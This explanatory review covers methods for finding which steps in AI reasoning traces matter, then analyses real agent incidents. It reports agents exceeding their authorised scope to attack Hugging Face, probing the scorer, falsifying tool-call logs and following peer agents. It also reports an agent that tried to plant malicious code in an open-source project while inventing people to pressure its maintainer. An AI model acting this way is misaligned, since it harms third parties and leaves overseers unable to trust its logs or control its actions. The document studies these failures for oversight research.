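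One of its examples shows why long-range links may be misleading. Deleting sentence 3 of a trace markedly affected sentence 19, but both sentences begin "The prosecution says" and mention a legal threshold, so the model may simply have been repeating familiar words.

### Whether importance can be read from the text

Many developers ask a language model to read a trace and point out the steps that mattered. Du and colleagues tested how well this works by comparing the steps a model pointed out with the consequential steps they had found by resampling.

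One study compared two kinds of reader, judges and critics. The judges were four Qwen models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, which rated each step's importance from −1 to 1. The critics were the same four models after further training on traces with known resampling results. Both read mathematical solutions that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with its thinking mode off, in which about 2% of steps were consequential.

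The score was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a reader ranks the consequential steps above the others. A random ranking scores about 0.02. Even a perfect reader could not score 1, because the reference labels come from a limited number of rollouts and some are wrong. Du and colleagues therefore calculated a noise ceiling by splitting each trace's rollouts in half and measuring how well the results from one half predicted the labels from the other.

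The best judge scored only a ninth of the ceiling on the five datasets used to train the critics, and a sixth on a dataset not used in their training. The critics did much better, but mainly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

| | Wrong final answer | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' score | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling for the score | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Share of the critics' top 0.5% of steps that were consequential | 55–60% | 8–16% |
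| Noise ceiling for that share | 61–62% | 72% |

Suppose a reviewer has 10,000 steps from correct solutions and time to check the 50 that a critic ranks highest. Between 4 and 8 of those would be consequential, compared with about 36 if the reviewer used a second set of rollouts to choose the steps instead. For wrong solutions, 28 to 30 of the critic's top 50 would be consequential, which is close to the limit. If the reviewer checked the top 2%, the critic's precision would fall to about half the limit.

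A critic's success on wrong solutions may come partly from learning to pick the step that states the final answer. That step is often consequential in wrong solutions, so a critic can pick it without identifying the mistake. Du and colleagues acknowledge this, and also suggest that obvious errors may be easier to spot than the idea that makes a solution work.

Larger critics did little better than small ones. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that the text of correct solutions may contain little usable information about which steps matter. More training examples might still help the critics, and the results come from only one small model solving math problems. But the finding is consistent with the failing-test example, in which two agents wrote identical text but different steps mattered for each.

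### Predicting importance from activations

The model's activations may contain information about a step's importance that its text lacks. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, trained small probes on activations to predict which sentences would score highly under resampling. It reports that the probes identified important steps reliably. Once trained, they use many orders of magnitude less compute than the hundreds of rollouts that resampling needs for each prompt, so a developer could use them to monitor an agent as it works.

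The study also argues that if importance can be read from activations, the resampling scores probably reflect something real about the model's computation rather than an artifact of how researchers measure it.

That conclusion needs a further test, because a probe can learn a measurement's biases as easily as its valid part. If a scoring method overrates planning sentences, a probe could still predict the inflated scores very well, because activations contain plenty of information about whether a sentence is a plan. A probe would give better evidence if it outperformed a trained critic reading the same text, or if it distinguished between sentences of the same type that have different effects. Changing the activations the probe relies on would then show whether the model uses them.

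### Tests that change how the model works

Every test that alters a trace assumes that the model keeps working the same way afterwards. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that it may not. In the study, gpt-oss-20b added pairs of three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the standard trace goes from 511 to 541, then 546.

Researchers first changed single numbers in 256 arithmetic reasoning traces. For example, if a step gives 511 and the next step is altered to read "611 + 30", a model that relies on the written number should continue with 641. On average, the model gave the answer that followed from the altered number in only 39.3% of cases. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it gave the original sum about half the time. It could have recalculated the sum, because the original question was still in its context.

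The researchers then let the model continue freely and labelled 60 of the results by hand. In 73% of them, the model corrected the wrong number. In 3%, it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In 23%, it reached the right answer by adding an odd extra step or ignoring its own working.

One explanation is that the model normally uses each written number but computes the answer another way when a number seems wrong. To test this, Kang and colleagues made the same change inside the network, one layer at a time, at one of the addition steps. The model mostly gave the answer that followed from the altered number when the change was in the middle layers (about 5 to 19), and mostly kept the original answer when it was in earlier or later layers. The researchers suggest that the early layers check the text for inconsistencies, so a change made after that check goes undetected.

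The layer results have another possible explanation. By the middle layers, the activations at a number may also contain information about the upcoming result, so copying them from another run could transfer more than the number. A further experiment addresses this problem better. The researchers changed the written number but made the model distribute its attention as it had in undisturbed runs on other sums. They report that the model shifted towards relying on the altered number, as they had predicted. As a control, they also imposed attention patterns from runs with an altered number, which separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of freezing attention at all.

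An experiment that plants an error can therefore underestimate how much a model relies on a step when nothing is wrong. Researchers can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because the bias may vary with the task. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's test with made-up words, changing the text had a larger effect than changing the activations. Resampled replacements should cause less of this disturbance than planted errors, since the model wrote them and they usually fit the surrounding text.

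### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran many agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to obtain a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. About 1,200 of the agents began exchanging messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why. For the investigation, two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

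They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent one another. AI agents did most of the reading. For 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, they tagged every reason in the transcript.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
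| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several tags, so the analysis agents also chose a main reason for each tagged agent. For about 60% of the agents, the main reason was understanding the scorer, and for about 30% it was finding solutions or earlier attempts. METR warns that these two reasons were often hard to tell apart and that it did not have time to check the tags carefully.

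According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had said the agents broke in to steal solutions. METR concludes that learning how the scorer worked was the more important motive. The agents' situation supports this. They had already found a way to calculate the flag for any task, and many were confident their task had no legitimate solution. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. A stolen answer would not have solved that problem, but records of earlier attempts might have helped them understand the scorer.

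The agents' belief was false. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI used no such check, and an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. Someone who studied only the test's software would have missed this cause, because it existed only in the agents' beliefs about the test.

METR found strong evidence against one innocent explanation, that the agents thought the attack was part of their task. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often wrote that the behaviour was unintended, and METR saw no agent conclude that it was allowed. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". Another noted that the exploit was out of scope, then gave its reasons for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it."

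Those words don't show how much each reason contributed, even though they read like an explanation. The obvious test would be to rerun such an agent with a solvable task, without messages from its peers, or with a note saying that nobody would check its transcript. METR could not run this test on the internal OpenAI model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident.

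Some of the causes also lay outside the agent under study. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received assignments that originally came from a single coordinator. A method that scores only one agent's history would not trace the cause past the incoming message. To go further, an investigator has to trace each message to the agent that wrote it. METR's analysis agents found the exact tool call behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages.

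Agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, so the log showed a command or result that differed from what had happened. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The cases METR found were small and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. An attribution method starts from the recorded action, so on a falsified log it would explain an action the agent never took. METR also searched for agents planning to falsify their written reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, which gives some support to its use of that reasoning as evidence.

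The analysis agents were another weak point. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. One invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Another described an agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. METR noticed no deliberate deception but says it might have missed some. Even an honest analysis agent might pick the wrong steps, given how badly the untrained judges did on mathematics. Outside readers can check little of this, because OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning.

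The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. One researcher pointed out that the agents had learned in training to work with other agents in certain cases. That could explain why so many helped when asked, but METR did not investigate this possibility.

### Unsanctioned actions in a UK test

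The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had more runs to compare, because it gave seven models the same kind of cybersecurity challenge a total of 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI scanned all the transcripts automatically and had experts read them.

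It concludes that the agents acted as they did to complete the challenge. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, so instructions don't explain the deception. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. But the same behaviour appeared in runs where the agent had everything it needed, so the mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, though it may have made it more likely.

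The legal news service Out-Law reports that the institute's technical report also lists five possible contributing factors, including open internet access, disabled safeguards and the lack of any explicit instruction about what the agents must not do online. The institute set up factors like these as part of the test, so comparing the bad runs with the good ones can't show how much each contributed. Measuring that would take new runs with one factor changed at a time.

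The choice of model seems to have mattered. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 runs, out of 43 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, out of 35 attempts. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the runs were independent, but they were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others, which later agents found and used. Some of the 10 runs may therefore share a single cause.

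The main question AISI leaves open is when the agent understood that its actions were real, and how far it thought it was in a fictional test. AISI describes the evidence so far as mixed. The answer affects what we can infer about the model from the incident, because an agent that knew the maintainer was real chose to deceive a person, while one that thought the maintainer was fictional misunderstood its situation. The agent's written reasoning can't settle the question alone, since Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5's written justifications can be invalid.

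### The argument from accountability

O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds*, an article in the legal and security publication Lawfare, that AI systems people can't monitor undermine accountability, and that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise the systems. They begin with the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents involving agents from Anthropic and Google.

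The attack shows what investigators would lose without agents' written reasoning. Agents searched private datasets, which could have been an attempt to steal answers or to learn about the scorer. METR relied heavily on this reasoning to tell which. The reasoning also revealed a false belief about the transcript check, a belief OpenAI could have corrected with a sentence in the prompt.

To hold someone accountable for an agent's attack, a court or regulator would also need to know what caused it, and a ranking of steps is not enough to establish that. If the agent attacked because its task was impossible, the people who built the benchmark could have prevented it, but if training had taught it to go along with its peers, only the developer could have. METR could not determine which of these caused the attack without access to the model.
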